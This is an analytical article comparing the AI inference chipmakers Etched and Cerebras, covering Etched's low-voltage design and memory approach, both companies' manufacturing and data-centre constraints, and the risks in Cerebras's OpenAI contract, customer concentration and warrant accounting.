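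| Design | Number of circuits | Work per second | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal voltage and clock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half voltage, half clock | 1 | ½ | ⅛ |
| Half voltage, half clock | 2 | 1 | ¼ |
| Half voltage, half clock | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The chip does the original amount of work for a quarter of the power if it has twice as many circuits, and four times the work for the original power if it has eight times as many. Etched's claim to fit "multiple times" the arithmetic of other AI chips into the same space depends on adding circuits in this way.

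The first drawback of extra arithmetic circuits is the area they take up. Sequoia Capital describes Etched's chip as "full-reticle", which means close to the size limit for an ordinary chip, so the extra circuits have to displace something else. Etched's 2024 transistor count suggests there is room. If arithmetic circuits use 3.3 percent of a GPU's transistors, twice as many would use 6.6 percent and eight times as many would use 26 percent. The actual share would be higher, because the additional circuits also need registers and wiring.

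Halving the supply voltage can also slow the clock by much more than half. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. If the threshold is 0.3 volts and the designers cut the supply from 0.75 volts to 0.375, the margin above the threshold shrinks from 0.45 volts to 0.075. By a standard approximation, the clock then falls to about a fifth of its original speed, and the chip would need five times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. With a threshold of 0.2 volts, the clock would run at almost 60 percent of that original speed.

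However, transistors with a lower threshold leak more. Leakage is current that flows even when a transistor is off, and it rises roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volts the threshold is lowered. If leakage makes up 10 percent of an ordinary circuit's power, it would raise the total in the table's third row from 25 percent of the original power to about 33 percent. If the leakage current then grew tenfold, the total would be over 120 percent, and lowering the voltage would have saved nothing. Designers therefore have to find a threshold low enough to keep the clock reasonably fast but high enough to limit leakage.

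Manufacturing variation makes that choice harder. No two transistors have the same threshold, and the slowest circuits limit the clock speed for all the others. In the example with a 0.3-volt threshold, a transistor whose threshold is 0.03 volts too high is about 9 percent slower at the normal voltage but almost 50 percent slower at the low one. This fits what Uberti said on TBPN. He said Etched worked with TSMC on transistors that run at much lower voltage, and that manufacturing gets harder as the voltage falls. Etched has not published what share of its chips work at the intended voltage and clock speed.

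Low voltage also complicates the power supply. Delivering the same power at half the voltage takes twice the current, which quadruples the losses in the wiring. Etched has designed its own voltage regulators and cold plates (metal plates that carry heat from the chips to the coolant), which makes sense if its arithmetic circuits draw large currents.

The power saving for the whole chip is smaller than the saving in the math blocks, because memory and the links between chips still need power. If the math blocks use half a chip's power and Etched cuts that by three-quarters, the chip uses 62.5 percent of its former power and produces 1.6 times as many tokens per joule. The gain should be largest in prefill, which needs the most arithmetic, and smallest in decode at small batch sizes, which uses most of its energy moving data.

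Etched claims that its chip can run trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models at more than 80 percent of peak arithmetic without throttling. That would be impressive if confirmed, but utilisation alone doesn't show how fast a chip is. At 80 percent, a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second would perform 800 trillion, less than the 1,125 trillion a B200 would perform at 50 percent. Etched has not published its chip's peak, or the batch size and prompt length behind the claim. *Investing in Etched*, by Sachidananda for the investor Radical Ventures, says the chip has more arithmetic per watt than any other processor but gives no figure. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, notes that Etched hasn't disclosed how the math blocks work.

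### Cluster-scale memory

Etched's second technique, which it calls cluster-scale memory, targets decode. Each rack combines HBM with SRAM, which holds the data the chips need fastest. A link Etched designed lets chips read one another's memory with little delay, so software can treat all the memory as one pool.

The delay matters because chips that share a model have to exchange partial results in every layer. Deutscher relays a Wall Street Journal report that Etched's link completes some communication tasks in 700 milliseconds, compared with 4,000 for rival chips. The unit must be wrong, since a single token could take minutes at four seconds per exchange. The correct unit is probably nanoseconds, which would make the times 0.7 and 4 microseconds.

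If those figures describe a complete exchange among the chips, the difference would be large. Take a 70-billion-parameter model with one-byte weights on 72 chips, and assume that each chip has a B200's bandwidth, since Etched hasn't published its own. Reading the weights takes about 0.12 milliseconds per token. With 80 layers and two exchanges in each, the chips exchange data 160 times per token:

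| Time per exchange | Communication per token | Reading per token | Maximum speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 microseconds | 0.64 ms | 0.12 ms | about 1,300 tokens per second |
| 0.7 microseconds | 0.11 ms | 0.12 ms | about 4,300 tokens per second |

A faster link could therefore more than triple the speed for one user without faster memory. This estimate is more generous than the formula in the first section because it assumes that an exchange takes the same time however many chips take part. It also leaves out the software delays that keep real systems far below such limits. Deutscher's article doesn't identify the communication tasks or the rival chips, so the sixfold difference may not apply to the exchanges that matter most in decode.

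SRAM probably contributes less than the link does. Sachidananda describes a shared SRAM pool "significantly larger than modern GPUs." By Wafer's count, an H100 has about 130 megabytes of SRAM in its caches and registers. If each Etched chip had twice that, 72 chips would hold about 19 gigabytes in total, and a thousand chips about 260. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, so most of them would have to stay in HBM with 72 chips, and nearly half with a thousand. In July Etched was recruiting people to work on thousand-chip domains (groups connected closely enough to work as one machine), which suggests it is still developing systems of that size.

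Etched's approach avoids Cerebras's main problem, limited memory capacity, because HBM can hold large models and long texts. But unless much of the data fits in SRAM, decode speed still depends on the bandwidth of HBM, which GPUs also use, and Etched would have to beat Nvidia mainly through faster links and more chips per model. SRAM and low-voltage operation also compete for space on the chip, because low voltage requires extra arithmetic circuits.

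### The evidence so far

The evidence that the chip works is strong. TSMC made it on N4P, an improved version of its 5-nanometre process, and Etched says that the first version, A0, worked. New chips often need at least one revision, which can add months. Raghuram and Wang write that Etched had the chips running less than two months after receiving them, compared with an industry norm of six to nine months. Sequoia Capital writes that Etched had its first cluster running a wide range of models within 40 days. Sequoia and Raghuram and Wang's firm are both investors in Etched, but the company would have had trouble delivering a rack in July if the chip had serious faults.

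Jane Street, Etched's first customer and a major investor, has tested the chip and said it was "pleased with the early results". The firm praised the precision that Etched's approach will provide for its most demanding work, but didn't mention speed, power or cost. Its statement is good evidence that a demanding customer found the hardware usable, but weak evidence that the chip outperforms a GPU.

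Accounts of what Jane Street does with the rack also differ. On 18 August, Hamid wrote that the firm was "already running production workloads" on it. In a press release the same day, Etched (2026) made the weaker claim that Jane Street was "actively deploying" the technology into its workloads. StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* quotes Uberti as saying that Jane Street was putting the cluster into production. Jane Street itself confirmed only that the rack was running in its data centre. The safest reading is that regular use was starting in August.

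Raghuram and Wang reported in July that other customers were running workloads on Etched's hardware remotely, and Deutscher writes that prospective buyers can test the chips on a 2-megawatt cluster at the company's headquarters. This access counts in Etched's favour, because a company with poor hardware would have reason to keep buyers from testing it. Etched says early customer tests show the best throughput, latency and power efficiency available, but it has not released the results.

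Sequoia makes the boldest claim, that the system is "Pareto dominant" on standard throughput-interactivity curves, which would mean it beats every rival at every speed a user might want. Sequoia didn't publish the curve or name the models and competing machines, so outsiders can't check the claim. Investors see private test results before they invest, so their enthusiasm is some evidence that the chip works well, but they also profit if others believe them. Raghuram and Wang write for Andreessen Horowitz, which warns readers that it hasn't independently verified information from the companies it invests in.

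In June Etched promised to share more about performance over the summer, but its posts in July and August gave no speeds, power measurements or prices. No independent benchmark of its hardware appears to have been public by early December. Neither InferenceX nor MLPerf, the industry's main benchmark for comparing AI hardware, seems to include an Etched result.

### What a benchmark would have to measure

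MLPerf would be a useful start but might not be enough to verify Etched's claims. In its April 2026 round, Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted results for different system sizes, models and scenarios, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the results only partly comparable. InferenceX suits Etched's claims better. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, it is independent and reproducible, and covers fixed-length requests and long, multi-turn coding sessions.

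A decisive test would run the same large mixture-of-experts model on an Etched rack, as sold to customers, and on Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Testers would measure each rack's power use over several hours, long enough for heat to slow the chips, and record total throughput at speeds of about 50, 200 and 500 tokens per second per user. They would also need each system's price to calculate the cost per token. Blackwell would be too easy a comparison, because Amazon's and Google's chips already match or beat its late version on cost.

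Different workloads would test Etched's two techniques separately. Handling long new prompts with short answers is mostly prefill, so a clear lead in tokens per joule on that work would support the claims for low-voltage inference. Generating long answers for a few users at a time depends on memory and communication, so it would test cluster-scale memory. If Etched led only at 50 tokens per second, it could still compete for the high-volume work that makes up most of Nvidia's business, but if it led only at 500, it would be competing with Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq-based racks for customers who pay extra for speed.

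A lead of 20 or 30 percent over Vera Rubin could disappear with Nvidia's next generation, because the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs has grown by almost 50 percent a year. Etched is developing three generations of hardware in parallel, according to StorageNewsletter, and Uberti expects the second to take much less time than the three years he says the first took. A lead of two times or more in cost per token would give Etched time to deliver that second generation.

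## Can Cerebras and Etched build and power enough machines?

Cerebras can probably get enough chips, but it is short of data centres to run them in. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said on 12 November 2026 that delays to data-centre contracts had put the first part of the capacity promised to OpenAI behind schedule, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras Systems首席执行官：由于数据中心容量* (2026). Etched shipped its first rack in July but has yet to show that it can manufacture in volume.

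The table follows a machine from TSMC's factory to a working data centre.

| Step | Cerebras | Etched |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | TSMC's 5-nanometre process | TSMC's N4P, an improved version of the same process |
| Advanced packaging | its own method | needed to join each chip to its HBM |
| HBM | none in its own machines | needed for every chip |
| Assembly | contract manufacturers | its own factory in Taiwan and a prototyping lab in San Jose |
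| Power and buildings | leases sites for its own cloud | mostly the customer's job |

### Wafers and packaging

Neither company needs many wafers by TSMC's standards. A rack of Cerebras's new CS-4 holds three wafers and uses about 130 kilowatts, so the 750 megawatts promised to OpenAI would take about 17,300 wafers, and TSMC can make around 17 million a year. Those 17,300 wafers would cost about $350 million, at roughly $20,000 each before the custom wiring.

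Etched needs even fewer wafers for the same power. An ordinary wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size. Etched hasn't published how much power each chip and its share of the rack use, but if the figure were 1.5 kilowatts, a gigawatt of machines would take about 11,000 wafers, plus some to replace faulty chips.

Even a small order has to wait for manufacturing capacity, and the wait is longer for some processes than for others. Cerebras wrote in August that it had secured the wafers it needs, and that it avoids three things in short supply: HBM, TSMC's 3-nanometre process and CoWoS. CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting a processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin piece of silicon. Feldman told analysts that 5-nanometre wafers are cheaper and easier to get, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. Cerebras benefits if investors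 believe its rivals are short of parts, but Etched also names memory as a bottleneck.

Etched also benefits from using an older process, but unlike Cerebras, it needs advanced packaging. One of its investors, VentureTech Alliance, is linked to TSMC (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street*). The link may help Etched get engineers' attention and early production slots, but it is unlikely to put Etched ahead of Nvidia when packaging runs short, because Nvidia's orders are so much larger.

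### Memory

HBM is a much bigger expense for Etched than wafers. Suppose each chip has 192 gigabytes, as Nvidia's B200 does. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips, which would need 128 million gigabytes of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that would cost $1.9 billion, more than the $1.5 billion Etched raised in its three latest rounds.

SK Hynix, one of only three large HBM manufacturers, invested in the July round. Etched announced the investment without mentioning a supply agreement. SK Hynix's stake must be small, because all the investors in the round together bought only 2.9 percent of Etched. The stake gives SK Hynix some reason to want Etched to succeed, but it has a stronger reason to sell its memory to whoever pays most and orders furthest ahead.

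Cerebras's finance chief, Bob Komin, argued in August that the cost of HBM forces chipmakers to raise prices or accept lower margins. Nvidia shows little sign of this, with a gross margin of almost 75 percent in its latest quarter. A startup that buys far less memory and is still trying to win customers on cost would find higher memory prices harder to absorb.

Cerebras also depends partly on HBM, because it plans to run prefill on racks of AMD GPUs that use it. If AMD can't get enough HBM, Cerebras can still run prefill on its own wafers, but it would lose the extra output it expects from combining them with AMD's GPUs.

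### Factories

Cerebras pays contract manufacturers to assemble its machines, and in 2026 it added production lines at three of them: Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It aims to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during the year. In August Komin put capacity at four times its level in the first half of 2025. If capacity didn't fall between the first half of 2025 and the start of 2026, meeting the target would require at least two and a half times the August capacity by December. Komin said Cerebras had also contracted for enough factory space to expand three to four times more in 2027.

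These figures measure manufacturing capacity, not output. Core revenue roughly doubled in the year to the second quarter while manufacturing capacity quadrupled, so factories were probably not the main limit. Komin said some hardware customers were struggling to open data centres on time, which delays their orders.

Etched is at an earlier stage. It wrote in June that it had opened its Taiwan factory to keep engineering work going around the clock. Dozens of its engineers spent months overseas with suppliers. The company built a test centre and a prototyping lab at its San Jose office, and in July it was recruiting people to run its own lines for mounting components on circuit boards. Doing this work itself should let Etched fix faults quickly, but it also requires a company that had never made a product in volume to learn several kinds of manufacturing at once.

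In July Etched had "hundreds of millions of dollars worth" of machines in fabrication. *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) reports that, after Jane Street's rack arrived, Etched's chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said the company was now "sprinting on scaling production for the rest of our customers".

### Buildings and power for Cerebras's cloud

Cerebras's cloud business can't earn money from a finished machine until it has a building to run it in. The building needs a large grid connection, backup power and enough cooling, and a new one can take years to complete. "Buildings are the limiting factor," Feldman said in June, according to *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026). Cerebras's shares fell about 10 percent after the company warned that the shortage would reduce its margins.

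As a temporary measure, Cerebras leased back machines it had sold to cloud customers and used them to serve its own customers. The machines were already installed and powered, so Cerebras gained capacity without waiting for a building, but at a higher cost. Its core gross margin fell from 46.5 percent in the first quarter to 40.6 percent in the second. Komin estimated that the leases reduced the second-quarter margin by about 5 percentage points, or roughly $10 million. He expected the margin to reach its lowest point in the third quarter and recover as Cerebras opened data centres with its own machines.

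By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. Feldman listed 13 locations, averaging about 46 megawatts each, with six in the United States and the others in Canada, France, Finland and Norway. He said inference doesn't need the giant single sites that training does, so Cerebras can use smaller ones that the largest buyers might pass over. The northern locations may also suit its machines, which need cooler water than Nvidia's racks.

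Cloud companies that use Nvidia's GPUs have the same problem. In November 2025, CoreWeave, one of the largest, cut its forecast of that year's capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave blamed a data-centre developer for delays and that the affected customer agreed to a later delivery date. But Nvidia is less exposed than Cerebras to any single late building, because it can ship GPUs to another customer whose site is ready, whereas Cerebras's cloud loses the revenue until its own site opens.

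### The 750 megawatts promised to OpenAI

OpenAI expects the capacity to arrive in several stages through 2028. Cerebras gives one combined figure for its running and future sites, so outsiders have to estimate how much capacity it runs now.

Cloud revenue offers one way to estimate how many megawatts Cerebras's cloud systems use. Forty CS-3 systems use a megawatt and cost about $7 million a year, including power and space, on the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cerebras's core gross margin on cloud services was about 42 percent in the second quarter, so each megawatt should bring in about $12 million a year. Revenue from cloud and other services was $141.9 million in the third quarter, an annual rate of $568 million, which corresponds to about 47 megawatts.

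The balance sheet gives a similar result. Cerebras owned $987 million of property and equipment at the end of June. At $20 million of machines per megawatt, that would be 49 megawatts. Both estimates are crude, because the first treats all the revenue as rent for Cerebras's own machines and the second includes equipment that was not yet running. The true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

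The table shows the growth Cerebras would need to reach 750 megawatts in the nine quarters from the end of September 2026 to the end of 2028.

| Running in September 2026 | Growth needed per quarter | Time to double | Average addition per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 46% | 5.5 months | 27 MW |
| 50 MW | 35% | 7 months | 26 MW |
| 100 MW | 25% | 9 months | 24 MW |

The starting point has little effect on how much Cerebras must add each month, because nearly all the capacity is still to come. In the middle case, Cerebras would have to install about 200 CS-4 racks every month for more than two years, and each month's racks would use half as much power as everything it runs today. In the table, all the capacity goes to OpenAI, but Cerebras's other cloud customers need some of it, so the real requirement is higher.

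Cerebras's own plan is faster at first. Going from 50 megawatts to 600 by the end of 2027 means adding about 37 a month. At a steady pace toward 750, it would need only about 440 by then, so roughly 160 of the 600 megawatts could slip into 2028 without endangering the final deadline. But finishing a stage late could cause trouble with OpenAI long before that deadline. In the *Risk Factors* section of its share prospectus, Cerebras warns that customers may reduce or end their use of its products if it fails to expand fast enough. Even if every site under contract opens on time, Cerebras has to find at least another 150 megawatts to reach 750. It says it is considering sites that could supply gigawatts, but it hasn't signed for them.

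Cerebras's revenue forecast suggests that much of the new capacity will arrive late in 2027. In August the company planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027. Three times the $950 million it now expects for 2026 is about $2.9 billion. At $12 million per megawatt, that would require an average of 240 megawatts over the year, even if none of the revenue came from selling hardware. A steady climb from 50 megawatts to 600 would average 325. Management may be cautious, or may expect more delays like the one in November.

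Feldman said pairing the wafers with AMD's GPUs would help Cerebras work through its backlog. But OpenAI's order is measured in megawatts, so more efficient machines don't obviously reduce the number of buildings Cerebras has to find. When an analyst asked how the AMD racks would affect revenue from OpenAI, Feldman declined to discuss the details of the contract.

### Etched's distance from a gigawatt

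Etched uses its 2-megawatt cluster and new 10-megawatt lab mainly to test machines and develop new ones, so the two facilities are weak evidence of how many racks it can deliver. The company says it aims to reach "Gigawatt scale as quickly as possible", but neither its June nor its July announcement gives a date.

A gigawatt is a hundred times the capacity of the new lab and far more than customers are known to have ordered. If Etched charged $30 million per megawatt, the price assumed for GPUs in the earlier 10-megawatt example, its $1 billion in contracts would cover about 33 megawatts, and a gigawatt would require $30 billion in sales.

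If each rack used 110 kilowatts, the contracts would amount to about 300 racks. Supply-chain estimates put Nvidia's output of Vera Rubin racks at 12,000 in 2026. At that average rate, Nvidia's suppliers would make 300 racks in less than ten days. Etched could therefore fulfil all its contracts with a tiny share of the industry's manufacturing capacity. To reach a gigawatt, Etched would have to compete with Nvidia for memory and packaging, and it would need more than a few friendly suppliers.

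Etched sells racks to customers who mostly find their own power and buildings, so it needs less capital than Cerebras for the same amount of computing. The shortage of power and buildings can still affect Etched, because a customer whose data centre is late may delay delivery and payment, as some of Cerebras's hardware customers seem to have done. Small orders are less at risk, because a trading firm such as Jane Street can often fit a rack or two into space it already has.

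### Nvidia's supply commitments

By November, Nvidia had committed $390 billion to its suppliers, which is 260 times what Etched raised in its three latest rounds and about 45 times the cash and investments Cerebras held in June. Nvidia spent about $29 billion in its latest quarter on producing what it sold, and at that rate the commitments would cover more than three years of production. Nvidia expects to grow quickly, so it will probably use them up sooner.

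Commitments on this scale give suppliers a reason to build new factories and reserve much of the output for Nvidia. A smaller company then has to wait, pay more or design around the scarce parts. Cerebras has mostly designed around them, which makes it less vulnerable to Nvidia's buying power than Etched is. TSMC's older 5-nanometre process may also become easier to get as Nvidia moves its newest GPUs to 3 nanometres, although TSMC can convert some of the older lines to the newer process.

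The commitments are a risk for Nvidia too. If demand fell sharply, Nvidia would have to take parts it couldn't sell or pay to cancel the contracts, and it would probably cut prices to clear its stock. Etched and Cerebras would have smaller obligations to suppliers but would have to compete with much cheaper GPUs.

### What the new money can buy

The first stage of OpenAI's capacity is late, even though Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and investments and an unused $850 million credit line at the end of June. Cerebras could pay for production lines and leased machines, but it couldn't use its money to make a developer finish a building or a utility connect it sooner. Money matters more over a longer period, because a company that can pay in advance can reserve sites and order electrical equipment years ahead.

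Cerebras will also need much more money. Adding 700 megawatts would take about 16,000 wafers in CS-4 racks. SemiAnalysis estimated that the parts for each CS-3 cost $450,000, and it expects the CS-4 to cost about the same per wafer. At that price, the parts for the CS-4s would cost about $7.3 billion. CS-3s use less power each, so Cerebras would need more of them, and their parts would cost about $12.6 billion. Komin said OpenAI will repay a large part of the remaining construction costs. But Cerebras also has to pay for staff, research and capacity for other customers. Wheatley reports that it was considering new financing in November.

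The $1 billion Etched raised over the summer is enough to buy parts months before customers pay for racks. It could cover much of the cost of the first $1 billion in contracts, depending on Etched's margins and deposits. It could not finance a gigawatt of machines, for which memory alone might cost almost $2 billion. To build that many, Etched would have to borrow, collect large deposits or use the income from each batch to build the next. Etched also needs months of regular use to learn which parts fail, and more money can't shorten that time.

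Cerebras's progress will be fairly easy to follow. It should deliver OpenAI's first stage early in 2027, report how many megawatts are running, and have at least 440 by the end of that year. A core gross margin back above 46 percent would suggest that its own data centres were replacing leased machines. Revenue from Microsoft's order, which Feldman expects to begin in the first quarter of 2027, would show that Cerebras can supply other large customers while it catches up on deliveries to OpenAI.

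Etched has further to go than Cerebras, so smaller steps would count as evidence of progress. Racks in regular use at several customers' sites would be better evidence than another laboratory, and delivering 10 megawatts or more to one customer would show that Etched can repeat its work at scale. A signed HBM supply contract with stated volumes would make the gigawatt target more believable than SK Hynix's investment does.

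## How firm are the contracts and the valuations?

On 4 December 2026, Cerebras's shares fell almost 18 percent to $105.36 without any bad news from the company. The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20 percent below its revenue target for the quarter (Prior 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*). Most of Cerebras's contracted sales are to OpenAI, so Cerebras depends on OpenAI being able to pay for machines over several years. Etched has fewer contracts and has disclosed much less about them.

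### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think both companies' sales depend on a few parties that have reasons besides the product to support the companies. OpenAI has lent Cerebras money and holds rights to its shares. AMD owns shares in Cerebras and is to supply it with racks. Jane Street led Etched's largest funding round and received its first rack.

A customer that owns part of a supplier can recover the cost of a purchase on paper, because the sale can raise the value of its stake. Suppose investors value a startup at 20 times its yearly sales, and a firm that owns 5 percent of it buys $10 million of its machines. If the multiple holds, the purchase adds $200 million to the startup's value and $10 million to the firm's stake. Even if the firm never uses the machines, it breaks even on paper, and with a larger stake it would have a paper gain. A higher multiple reduces the stake needed to break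 even.

At 45 times sales, buyers are paying in advance for many years of growth, and losing one large customer could undo much of that growth. TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) judged in April that Cerebras had still not dealt with its dependence on a few customers or its exposure to international politics.

The companies' defenders can reply that new kinds of hardware usually start with a few large buyers, and that customers often help to finance a supplier whose capacity they need. If a supplier lends a customer the money to buy its products, the sale may not reflect real demand. In this case the customer, OpenAI, lent money to the supplier, so OpenAI has more to lose if Cerebras fails.

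### G42 and the first attempt to go public

Cerebras depended on one customer long before it signed with OpenAI. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, provided 83 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the prospectus Cerebras filed that September. G42 had also agreed to buy about $335 million of Cerebras shares.

That share purchase led to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign stakes in American companies for national security risks. American officials had worried that G42's past links with Chinese companies, including Huawei, could give China access to advanced chips. The companies changed the deal so G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced at the end of March 2025 that the committee had cleared it.

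Cerebras withdrew its application to go public in October 2025, just after raising money privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* links the withdrawal to regulatory scrutiny and concern about G42's share of Cerebras's revenue. According to Claw Times, a small news site, Cerebras said it withdrew to add information about its finances and strategy. The regulatory review had ended six months earlier, so it can't have been the immediate cause, though it had kept Cerebras from going public while it was pending.

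The G42 share deal also distorted Cerebras's profits. Cerebras had a contract to sell shares later on fixed terms, which it recorded as a liability that grew as the company became more valuable. Other expenses, mostly non-cash, came to $378 million in 2024. When the contract ended in 2025, Cerebras recorded a gain of $363 million. Its reported profit of $238 million for 2025 is therefore a poor measure of the business's performance. The operating loss, which excludes such items, grew from $101 million in 2024 to $146 million in 2025.

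Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* lists the largest customers' shares of revenue without naming the customers. "Customer B" provided 85 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in 2025, and "Customer A" provided 62 percent in 2025. Customer B must be G42, given G42's share of revenue in early 2024. Customer A is probably the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is also in Abu Dhabi, because Cerebras' second-quarter *Form 8-K* (2026) lists the university with OpenAI, G42 and Amazon among the customers Cerebras depends on.

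If so, two customers in one city provided 86 percent of revenue in 2025, and one of them alone had provided 85 percent the year before. Revenue from all other customers rose from about $44 million to $71 million. That is healthy growth, but $71 million is very little for a company that investors valued at $23 billion two months later.

The customer mix has changed since then. OpenAI provided 34 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Prior, or about $72 million. At the earlier estimate of $12 million a year per megawatt, that quarterly amount corresponds to roughly 24 megawatts.

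### The OpenAI contract

OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The companies announced the deal on 14 January without giving a price. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited unnamed sources who valued it at more than $10 billion. Cerebras valued the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion in its prospectus.

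The contract was probably already worth $20 billion when Bloomberg's sources put it at "more than $10 billion." Stock Analysis lists Cerebras's remaining performance obligations, the contracted sales it has yet to deliver, at $24.6 billion at the end of December 2025, and no other known customer could account for that much. If so, OpenAI accounted for at least four-fifths of those obligations.

Claw Times, relaying CNBC's account of the April filing, reports that Cerebras has to make 250 megawatts available each year from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030. The obligations exclude that option because OpenAI can decline it.

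#### Whether OpenAI can leave

Under US accounting rules, a company can count a future sale among its remaining performance obligations only if the customer would have to pay a substantial penalty to cancel. That is some reassurance about the other 750 megawatts, because OpenAI can't cancel them without such a penalty just because it finishes its own chip or no longer wants the capacity.

That protection depends on Cerebras delivering, and its second-quarter filing lists failure to meet its obligations to OpenAI as a risk to the business. Data-centre delays have already made the first stage late, which may give OpenAI some leverage to renegotiate. In the third quarter, OpenAI was using only about a tenth of the first year's 250 megawatts, by the estimate above.

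#### How profitable the contract is

At $20 billion for 750 megawatts, Cerebras earns about $26.7 million per megawatt. Whether that is a good price depends on how many years Cerebras has to run each megawatt to earn it. The table uses the earlier estimate that a megawatt of CS-3 systems costs about $7 million a year. On the same assumptions, a megawatt of CS-4s, which contains fewer wafers, costs about $4.6 million a year.

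| Years of service per megawatt | Revenue per megawatt per year | Gross margin with CS-3s | Gross margin with CS-4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $13.3 million | 48% | 65% |
| 3 | $8.9 million | 21% | 48% |
| 4 | $6.7 million | –5% | 31% |
| 5 | $5.3 million | –31% | 14% |

These margin estimates are probably somewhat low, since the contract is worth "more than" $20 billion and some customers pay separately for part of the data-centre costs. Still, with a four-year term Cerebras would roughly break even on its older machines, so its profits depend heavily on the newer ones.

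Morgan Stanley's forecast suggests a shorter term. Sacra reports that the bank expects Cerebras to reach $8 billion in revenue in 2028, mostly from OpenAI. If $6 billion of that came from OpenAI, with all 750 megawatts running, each megawatt would earn $8 million a year and use up its $26.7 million in a little over three years. If all $8 billion came from OpenAI, it would take two and a half. A short term is good for margins, but OpenAI could then start leaving around 2030, when Cerebras would own hundreds of megawatts of ageing machines. (Morgan Stanley was also an underwriter of Cerebras's public offering and agreed to enlarge its credit line, so it isn't a disinterested forecaster.)

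#### The loan and OpenAI's finances

Claw Times reports that OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion in January at 6 percent interest to build data-centre infrastructure. At the end of June, Cerebras's balance sheet showed $918 million of the loan, including $736 million due within a year. Cerebras had ample cash, so repayment shouldn't be difficult.

A bigger worry is whether OpenAI can pay for everything it has ordered. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) relays the Journal's report that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion. That was nearly 20 percent below target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Prior adds that the figure had hardly moved since September. Before that it had grown quickly, from about $30 billion at the end of July, according to 鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差，AI板块遭重创，甲骨文跌逾5%，应用光电跌超10%*.

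Over four years, $20 billion is $5 billion a year, or a tenth of OpenAI's current revenue. OpenAI could afford that if Cerebras were its only supplier, but it has promised far more to others, and 鲍 reports that the company expects to lose about $280 billion in total by 2030. It will therefore have to pay Cerebras partly with investors' money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and was discussing another round in October, so a near-term default looks unlikely. A long period of weak growth would be more dangerous, because OpenAI would have to choose which suppliers to keep expanding with.

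It is hard to predict whether OpenAI would keep Cerebras when choosing which chip commitments to honor. OpenAI has a reason to keep Cerebras's machines because they run a service it can sell at a premium. But its own chip program and its Nvidia order are much larger and would cost more to abandon, and it can drop its option on another 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras at no cost.

### How a warrant reduces revenue

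OpenAI also received a warrant in December 2025 to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares for a thousandth of a cent each. It gets the shares only as it meets certain conditions. Claw Times reports that it receives all of them only if it buys 2 gigawatts, which means using the whole option.

US accounting rules treat such a warrant as a discount. Suppose a customer agrees to buy $1,000 of computing in ten instalments of $100, and the supplier gives it a warrant for 10 shares worth $10 each. The warrant is worth $100, a tenth of the contract, so the supplier takes $10 off its reported revenue for each instalment. If the computing costs the supplier $60 per instalment, the accounts look like this:

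| Per instalment | Without the warrant | With the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the customer | $100 | $100 |
| Reduction for the warrant | – | $10 |
| Reported revenue | $100 | $90 |
| Cost of the computing | $60 | $60 |
| Gross profit | $40 | $30 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 33% |

The supplier receives the same cash in both cases. Cerebras therefore adds the $10 back when it calculates core revenue, arguing that the reduction is unrelated to its prices, volumes or costs. But the supplier's shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. If the supplier had sold the 10 shares to someone else for $100 and cut its price by the same amount, it would have had the same cash, and nobody would have added the discount back. GAAP revenue is the better measure of what customers pay, and core revenue of how much business Cerebras is doing.

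The rules also fix the value of a warrant on the day the supplier grants it. If the shares in the example rose to $30, the customer's warrant would be worth $300, but the supplier would still deduct only $10 from each instalment.

At $105.36 a share, OpenAI's whole warrant would be worth about $3.5 billion. Assuming OpenAI receives shares in proportion to the megawatts it buys, the first 750 megawatts would bring it 12.5 million shares worth $1.3 billion, or about 7 percent of a $20 billion contract. That is a sizeable discount, but OpenAI would still pay more than nine-tenths of the price with its own money, so the contract isn't circular.

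At the end of June, Cerebras had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet, up from $152 million six months earlier. It will subtract this amount from revenue over the coming years, so GAAP revenue will probably stay below core revenue until the OpenAI contract ends.

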